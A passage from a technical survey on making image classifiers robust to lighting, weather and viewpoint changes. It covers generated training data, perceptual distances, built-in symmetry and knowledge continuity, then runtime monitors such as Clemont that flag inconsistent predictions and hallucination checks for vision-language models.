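The results for lighting are less favourable. Wong and Kolter photographed about a thousand real scenes under 25 kinds of lighting each, and trained models to label the material at every pixel. Compared with training on the real photographs, training on the worst generated lighting raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 27.1% to 35.4%, but lowered accuracy under ordinary lighting changes from 45.2% to 41.7%. Training on randomly generated lighting gave lower accuracy than the real photographs on both measures. So if enough real photographs exist, a generator is worth the effort only when worst-case accuracy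 matters.

Wong and Kolter set two conditions for a good generator. The set S(x) must contain a close match for every real changed image, and random draws must be likely to produce such images. Neither condition excludes images that show something different from x. A set containing every possible image would meet the first condition, and a model robust over that set would give every image the same label.

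Robey and colleagues' generator learns from two separate collections, such as traffic signs with and without snow, instead of matched pairs. It splits each picture into its content and eight numbers that describe the conditions. Data is much easier to collect without pairs, but it is harder to check that only the weather has changed. The classifier became more accurate as the generator improved. After ten training steps, the generator produced only noise, and the classifier was about as accurate as one trained without it. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents the method again, with results on handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs.

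### Training against a perceptual distance

Sometimes nobody knows which changes to expect. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, therefore train against all changes that people would barely see, whatever their kind. They measure visibility with LPIPS, a distance that compares how a network processes two images:

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖

Here φ(x) lists the outputs of all the network's layers, scaled so that large layers do not dominate. At each training step, the program searches within a set LPIPS distance for the image that raises the loss most.

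Laidlaw and colleagues tested their perceptually trained model on a 100-class subset of ImageNet with five attacks: small L2 and L-infinity changes, slight warping, recolouring, and changes based on JPEG compression. An image counted as correct only if the model classified it correctly under all five. The perceptually trained model, whose training included none of these attacks, scored 32.5%, compared with 12.3% for a model trained against L2 changes and 0.5% for one trained against L-infinity changes.

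This is a good choice against an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed, but snow on a van or a new viewpoint is plainly visible and falls outside the limit. Each step of the search also has to run the distance network, unless it is the same network as the classifier. The protection depends on how accurate the distance is. In a survey, LPIPS agreed well with people's judgements across seven kinds of attack, but it can still underrate changes that alter what the image shows. If the model learns to ignore those changes too, testing it on edits that should change the answer will reveal the problem.

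### Building the symmetry into the model

Training only encourages similar outputs, while the design of a model can sometimes guarantee identical ones. If R turns an image by 90° and F returns the scores for all labels, an engineer can average the scores over all four positions:

F̄(x) = ¼ × (F(x) + F(Rx) + F(R²x) + F(R³x))

Turning x by 90° only reorders the four terms, because four turns restore the original image. The guarantee therefore holds for any model F, even an untrained one, but it requires running F four times per image. Another option is to build the symmetry into the network's layers by applying each filter in four orientations.

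This works for quarter turns because they move every pixel exactly onto another pixel position. A tilt of 10° requires interpolation, so the symmetry is only approximate, and repeated brightness offsets never lead back to the original image. Even symmetries that designers intend can hold only partly. Engstrom and colleagues note that researchers introduced convolutional layers to make networks invariant to shifts. Yet in the earlier grid test, shifts alone caused the ImageNet network to make many more errors. Such networks skip pixels when they shrink the image between layers, and a shift also pushes part of the picture out of the frame.

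A model can also rotate every image to a standard pose before classifying it. If a(x) is the estimated angle, the model computes F(f(x, −a(x))). Apart from the effects of interpolation and cropping, the output stays the same if rotating the image by e raises the estimate by exactly e. This method runs the classifier only once, plus the angle estimate, but a wrong estimate can rotate an easy upright picture into a difficult position. A vision-language model may estimate the angle poorly, since even GPT-5 often misjudged the angle of sideways photographs in *RotBench*.

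Built-in symmetry suits images with no natural upright position, such as many microscope and satellite pictures, but it is dangerous if even a few classes depend on orientation. A digit classifier that averages over quarter turns gives identical scores to an upright 6 and the same shape turned into a 9, so it cannot learn to tell them apart. Training can also work better than a symmetric design. In the 2019 study of invariance-inducing regularization, networks trained with the penalty did better on transformed images than networks designed for spatial symmetry.

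### Voting over synthesized views

Engineers who cannot retrain a classifier can still change the inputs they give it. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification*, published in 2026, does this for radar images of military vehicles. A generative model uses one image to synthesize views from random directions and elevations. The classifier labels each view, and the most frequent label becomes the final prediction.

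The table compares this with a vote over 100 copies that each have faint pixel noise. The last attack adds three artificial reflection points to the vehicle.

| Attack | No defence | Noise vote | One synthesized view | Vote over ten views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 99.5% | 85.1% | 94.7% |
| Pixel changes up to 0.001 | 44.0% | 59.6% | 82.9% | 95.5% |
| Pixel changes up to 0.005 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.4% | 94.2% |
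| Three added reflections | 30.5% | 27.6% | 75.3% | 85.6% |

The gains under attack are large. Stronger noise did not help the competing method because it reduced accuracy to about 20% even without an attack. On unattacked images, the vote over ten views beats the undefended classifier but not the noise vote. A single synthesized view lowers accuracy by five points, so the generator probably loses or distorts some detail that identifies a vehicle. If the views failed independently, voting over ten of them would bring accuracy close to 100%, so the remaining errors show that most views of some images fail together.

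The cost of classifying one image is

N × (C_g + C_f)

for N views, where C_g is the cost of generating a view and C_f the cost of classifying it. Noise voting costs only N × C_f. The generator is a diffusion model, which runs a network many times per picture, so C_g is likely to dominate. This may be acceptable for a few important images but hardly for live video.

The attackers in these tests did not account for the generator, and the researchers leave stronger attacks to future work. An attacker who did account for it would look for changes that survive the synthesis, so the figures may overstate the protection. Unlike the smoothing methods described earlier, this vote has no robustness certificate. The tests also cover only attacks on single images, so they don't show whether two real radar images of a vehicle from different directions would get the same label.

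### Comparing images inside the network

Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Domain-Independent Certified Robustness via Knowledge Continuity*, need neither a list of changes nor a generator. They compare inputs by their internal representations, the values that a chosen layer k of the network computes from them. If two inputs are close together in that layer but have very different losses, the model is unstable there. The volatility of an input x is the average, over other inputs x′ from the data, of

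|L(x) − L(x′)| / d_k(x, x′)

where L is the loss on each input with its own label and d_k is the distance in layer k. A model is ε-knowledge continuous if its average volatility is below ε. A Lipschitz constant limits the steepest change between any two inputs, while knowledge continuity limits only an average over the data.

At each training step, Sun and colleagues pick a random layer, estimate its volatility from the inputs already in the batch, and add λ times this estimate to the loss. The method doesn't search for attacks, so training was up to two or three times as fast as with rival methods. Most of their tests use text. On film reviews, the method raised the accuracy of the language model BERT from 47.9% to 75.1% when an attack replaced words, and from 93.6% to 94.8% when the reviews were unaltered. But when they concentrated the method on early layers, accuracy on unaltered reviews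 fell to 87.0%. Their image tests cover only handwritten digits under pixel attacks, so the method is still unproven for changes in lighting or viewpoint.

The guarantee concerns inputs close to a chosen group A in layer k. In its simplest form, it states that among inputs within δ of the group, the share whose loss differs from that of other inputs by more than η on average is at most

εδ / (η × (1 − P(A)))

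where P(A) is the group's share of the data. The guarantee thus depends on the data distribution and on distances in the chosen layer. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that it does not protect against inputs from outside that distribution. A distance in layer k also doesn't tell an engineer how much snow or brightness it corresponds to.

The published bound also appears to be too strong. Suppose 1% of the images show vans in snow, and the model has a loss of 1 on all of them and 0 on everything else. In layer k, the snowy vans are close together and 10 units from the other images. Any two images with different losses then contribute 1/10, so we can set ε just above 0.1. For δ = 1 and η = 0.5, the formula gives a limit of about 20%. But the only images within 1 unit of a snowy van are other snowy vans, and the loss on each of them differs from the loss on other images by 0.99 on average, so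 the true share is 100%. A small cluster of failures hardly affects an average over all pairs, so low volatility cannot replace tests on snowy vans.

Volatility can also be low only because the values in layer k are large. If a network multiplies those values by ten and the next layer divides them by ten, its outputs stay the same but its volatility falls to a tenth. An engineer should therefore check whether the values in the layer grew during training.

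### Whether robustness carries over to other changes

The results for training against small pixel changes conflict. In Robey and colleagues' seven tests, this training left average accuracy about one point below ordinary training. On Wong and Kolter's three additional kinds of damage, training against L2 changes raised accuracy from 68.1% to 82.8%. The results may differ because blur and similar damage remove fine detail that these models have already learned to ignore, whereas brightness and haze alter large areas. AugMix, which combines random alterations with a consistency loss, was similarly uneven, gaining 15 points on the three additional kinds but only two on the other twelve.

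Robustness carries over better from mild to severe versions of the same change. Robey and colleagues trained a generator on traffic signs in clear and slightly hazy conditions, then tested the classifier in the thickest haze. The classifier identified 70.1% of the signs correctly, compared with 47.5% for an ordinary classifier trained on labelled images of both conditions. For snow, the figures were 70.7% and 60.9%.

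A generator trained on one kind of picture can help with another, but it helps less. An ordinary classifier recognised 52.0% of traffic signs in snow. Training on random copies from a generator trained on snowy traffic signs raised this to 74.5%. When the generator was trained on snowy ImageNet pictures instead, accuracy rose only to 62.2%, less than half the gain. Combined conditions are harder still. With both fog and low contrast, training on generated copies raised accuracy from 8.4% to 23.2%.

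These results come from 2020 and from older networks. Newer models learn from far more data, but the tests described earlier do not suggest that this makes them consistent. When *LANCE* edited photographs in 2023, CLIP, despite its training on images and text, lost about 14% of the correct answers it had given on unchanged reproductions, nearly twice ResNet-50's share. CLIP was also less accurate to begin with, so it may have been less sure of many of those answers.

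Vision-language models also often changed their answers in the December 2025 tests that showed questions as text and as images. Larger models may do better, but this needs to be tested on the changes that matter. A useful test excludes one family of changes, such as all kinds of weather, from training and compares the improvement on that family with the improvement on the others.

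## Monitoring a deployed model for inconsistent decisions

A monitor runs alongside a deployed model and detects conflicting decisions, such as the same van labelled "van" at noon and "bus" at dusk. It works without the correct label, because at least one of the two answers must be wrong.

This check ignores almost every possible input, but it works on a model of any size because it uses only inputs and outputs. Gupta and colleagues argue that formal verification usually fails on networks with more than 1,000 neurons. Their limit is too low, since DeepG handled hundreds of thousands of neurons, but the layer-by-layer proofs described earlier still haven't reached classifiers for full-size photographs. Class boundaries also matter only if the model receives images near them. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) makes a similar point about fairness, arguing that unfair treatment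 of two implausible, hypothetical inputs hardly matters in practice.

### How Clemont works

Clemont is the monitoring tool that Gupta and colleagues built. For each new image, it does the following:

1. A separate model computes the image's embedding.
2. Clemont searches its record for all earlier embeddings within a fixed radius.
3. If any of those earlier images received a different output, it raises an alarm.
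4. It shows a person the new image together with every earlier image that conflicts with it.
5. It adds the new embedding and output to the record.

The following sequence is invented, with embeddings of just two numbers and a radius of 1.

| Decision | Image | Embedding | Model's output | Distance to nearest earlier image | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Van in sunshine | (2.0, 3.0) | van | none | no alarm |
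| 2 | Same van at dusk | (2.6, 3.5) | bus | 0.78 | alarm |
| 3 | A real bus | (3.4, 2.4) | bus | 1.36 | no alarm |
| 4 | Same van under snow | (3.9, 4.6) | snowplough | 1.70 | no alarm |
| 5 | Snowy van again | (4.1, 4.4) | snowplough | 0.28 | no alarm |

At decision 2, the person sees two pictures of the van with different labels and can tell which label is wrong. The monitor misses the violation at decision 4 because the snow has moved the embedding too far from those of the earlier pictures of the van. At decision 5, the model repeats its mistake, and the monitor finds a close neighbour with the same label.

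### Results on attacked and damaged images

Gupta and colleagues took the best and worst models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, and gave them sequences of images, some deliberately altered. For adversarial perturbations, the monitor compared pixel values directly, using an L-infinity radius of 8/255 on the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 on ImageNet.

| Images | Worst model | Violations | Best model | Violations |
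|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36 million parameters | 94.8% | 366 million parameters | 19.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 11 million parameters | 34.4% | 267 million parameters | 31.6% |
| ImageNet | 26 million parameters | 76.7% | 198 million parameters | 18.6% |

The published table lists these rates under a percentage sign, with values such as 0.948, but they must be fractions, presumably of the attacked images. If they were percentages, the lowest-ranked CIFAR-10 model would have withstood 99% of the attacks.

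Some of these alarms may not point to a mistake. Bartoldson and colleagues, who built the best CIFAR-10 model, estimated that about 10% of the attacked images no longer fit their original label. If that is right, up to half of this model's violations could involve such images.

For semantic changes, the monitor used embeddings from DINOv2, a network that Meta trained on unlabelled images. The altered images had effects such as frost, fog or reduced contrast. Clemont found violations in every model, though training for robustness generally reduced them.

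The next table shows the cost of the simplest search, which compares each new image with every stored one.

| Test | Decisions | Numbers compared per image | Time per decision | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, attacked | 20,000 | 3,072 | 3.7 ms | 2.2 GB |
| CIFAR-100, attacked | 20,000 | 3,072 | 5.5 ms | 2.1 GB |
| ImageNet, attacked | 10,000 | 150,528 | 260 ms | 64 GB |
| CIFAR-10, damaged | 20,000 | 384 | 2.4 ms | 0.4 GB |
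| CIFAR-100, damaged | 20,000 | 384 | 4.5 ms | 0.4 GB |
| ImageNet, damaged | 10,000 | 384 | 33 ms | 0.4 GB |

Gupta and colleagues claim to monitor models with more than 350 million parameters and about 150,500 input values. These figures come from separate tests, since the 366-million-parameter model classified small CIFAR-10 images. This only slightly weakens the result, because the search time depends on the number of values compared, not on the model. However, the pixel monitor takes 260 ms per decision, so it can check only about four full-size photographs per second.

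### Growing records and late alarms

These tests are short compared with real use. A camera that records 30 images per second produces 10,000 in under six minutes and about 2.6 million in a day. If each embedding has 384 numbers of four bytes, a day's embeddings take up about 4 GB and a month's about 120 GB, not counting the images that a person needs to see after an alarm. By the end of the first day, comparing each new image with all the earlier ones means comparing about a billion pairs of numbers, 30 times per second.

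An index reduces this work by sorting the stored embeddings so that the search can skip most of them. Most indexes can't add entries one at a time, so Clemont indexes the older decisions, compares each new image with the most recent ones individually, and rebuilds the index at intervals. In the tests above, the simple search was nearly always faster because the records were small. Approximate search would save more time but could miss violations. Deleting old decisions keeps the record small, but the monitor then can't compare new decisions with the deleted ones.

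An alarm also comes too late to prevent the earlier of the two decisions. If that decision was wrong, the system may have acted on it weeks before. The alarm can still stop the later decision if the search finishes before the system acts on it.

### Why worse damage can set off fewer alarms

In most cases, Gupta and colleagues found fewer violations as the damage to an image got worse, the opposite of what one would expect. They suspect that heavy damage pushes an image's embedding out of the radius around the original, so the monitor no longer treats the two as equivalent and does not flag any difference in their labels. The monitor misses the snowy van in the invented example for the same reason.

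The rate of violations combines two quantities:

violation rate = share of pairs inside the radius × share of those pairs with different labels

The violation rate can fall even as the model becomes less consistent on the pairs that the monitor compares. Suppose that, under light damage, 90% of the altered images stay within the radius of their originals and 10% of those get a different label. The violation rate is then 9%. Under heavy damage, perhaps only 20% stay within the radius, but 40% of those get a different label. The violation rate is then 8%, although the model is four times as inconsistent on the compared pairs.

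Contrast was an exception to the trend. DINOv2 may be less sensitive to contrast than to other damage, which would keep more pairs inside the radius. Very low-contrast pictures may also all look like the same flat grey, which would bring images of different things close together. Measuring the distances would settle this.

A falling violation rate is therefore not evidence of robustness. Operators should also record how many images had at least one earlier neighbour, because a week without alarms is only weak evidence of robustness if hardly any images had one.

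### Choosing the radius and the embedding model

With a wider radius, the monitor catches more violations but also compares images that should get different labels. In the invented sequence, a radius of 1.8 would raise an alarm at decision 4, but also a false alarm at decision 3, where the model is right, because the real bus is only 1.52 from the van in sunshine.

Developers of chatbots have the same problem with semantic caches, which store answers and reuse them when a new question has a similar embedding. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) explains that, as with pixel radii, no threshold works if a question that needs a different answer is closer to the stored question than a harmless rewording is. Such cases are common because one added condition can change the answer while hardly moving the embedding. According to *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures*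 (2026), work on an earlier system called vCache showed that the similarities of correct and incorrect matches overlap heavily.

A radius also can't be carried over from one embedding model to another. In *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (2026), questions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.55 to their nearest neighbour under one text model. Under another, even random pairs of questions were more similar than that on average, so a threshold of 0.55 counted nearly every pair as a match. The researchers raised the threshold to 0.85, the typical nearest-neighbour similarity under the second model. This makes the two settings comparable, but they note that it doesn't show the matches are correct. Even with the same DINOv2 embedding, Gupta and colleagues used a radius of 7.5 for the CIFAR images and 12.5 for ImageNet.

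An engineer can choose a radius by collecting two sets of image pairs from the cameras in use. Each pair in the first set shows the same object under different conditions, and each pair in the second shows two objects that need different labels. If the embedding distances in the two sets hardly overlap, a radius between them will work. If they overlap a lot, the engineer needs a different embedding model.

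The right radius also depends on the length of the record. Suppose one in a million pairs of unrelated images falls within the radius. With 10,000 stored images, only about 1% of new images have an unrelated neighbour. After a day of video, with about 2.6 million images stored, each new image has 2.6 unrelated neighbours on average, and most of these neighbours will probably have a different label. A monitor that looks reliable in a short trial can therefore produce constant false alarms within a day.

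The embedding has to respond to whatever matters for the task, and it should not share the monitored model's mistakes. For an object detector, embedding a crop around each detected object would keep the background from dominating the comparison, but it would leave out any object the detector missed, such as a pedestrian.

### Checking several versions of each input

A monitor can also create its own pairs instead of waiting for a similar image to arrive. It alters each incoming image in ways that should keep its meaning, runs the model on the copies and compares the answers. This doesn't require a long record of past images and can finish before the system acts, but ten copies require ten more runs of the model.

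*HEDGE* (2025) applies this to vision-language models. It collects a model's answers about clean and distorted copies of an image, groups them by meaning, and uses their spread across the groups to estimate the risk of a hallucination, an answer the image does not support.

A single measure of disagreement can flag correct answers and miss wrong ones. *UHP Detection* (Ezzati, Rezaee and colleagues, 2026) shows a correct answer that varied a lot across altered inputs and a hallucination that hardly varied. Its method turns a yes-or-no question into a statement and its opposite, such as "There is a cat in the image" and "There is no cat in the image". It tests both statements on altered copies of the image, then tests reworded versions of them on the original image. A small classifier learns which patterns of agreement go with wrong answers.

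On AMBER, a hallucination benchmark, this method improved AUC-ROC by up to 18.7 percentage points over the strongest earlier methods that use only a model's outputs. AUC-ROC is the probability that a detector rates a random wrong answer as riskier than a random correct one. But the small classifier needs labelled training examples, and the method covers only yes-or-no questions.

Other checks leave the image unchanged. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) compares a model's caption with its answers to short questions. For example, a model may describe a potted plant and then answer "No" when asked whether the picture contains one. In a manual check, such contradictions were a reliable sign of a hallucination.

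Video makes comparison easier because neighbouring frames usually show the same objects. A developer can use the method in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020) to flag a car whose predicted class changes between frames, or one that disappears from the model's output and reappears within a set number of seconds. This check needs no embedding, but it depends on correctly matching the cars from frame to frame.

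### Errors that stay consistent

If a model always calls a certain van a bus, comparing supposedly equivalent inputs can miss the error. *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) proposes input edits that should change the answer by a known amount. It uses charts, where a program can change the data and redraw the picture.

Suppose a bar has a true value of 40, and the model reads every bar 10 too high, so it answers 50. Changing the chart's colours leaves the answer at 50, and the error stays hidden. If the program doubles every value in the data, the bar's true value becomes 80 and the model answers 90. Doubling its original answer gives 100, so the two answers conflict, which reveals an error even if nobody knows the true value.

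In general, let e be the model's error, which turns the true answer a into e(a), and let φ be the change that the edit should make to the answer. The edit misses the error exactly when

e(φ(a)) = φ(e(a))

Edits that leave the correct answer unchanged can't reveal an error that the model makes on both versions, so adding more meaning-preserving edits doesn't help. Doubling every value in the data reveals a fixed offset, but not a model that reads every value as twice its size. Adding a constant to every value reveals the doubling error but misses the offset. Khanbayov and Kurban prove that the two edits together detect every error that consists of multiplying by a constant and adding another.

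Confused labels are harder to catch because swapping two labels in a chart won't reveal that a model always mixes them up. Moving all the labels in a cycle works better. On 150 charts with six labels each, it flagged 44.0% of the label errors, compared with 5.3% for swaps.

The same reasoning applies to some camera images. Suppose a detector places every box 10 columns too far to the right. Shifting the image doesn't reveal the error, because the true position and the reported one move equally, but mirroring the image does. In an image 224 columns wide, an object centred at column 100 gets a box centred at 110. After mirroring, the object is at 124 and the detector places its box at 134, whereas the mirror image of the original box is at 114.

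A consistently wrong class label is harder to detect, because no simple formula turns a picture of a van into a picture of a bus. A generative editor could make that change, but someone would have to check the result. Otherwise, only a person who labels a sample of the incoming images will notice that the model always mislabels the van.
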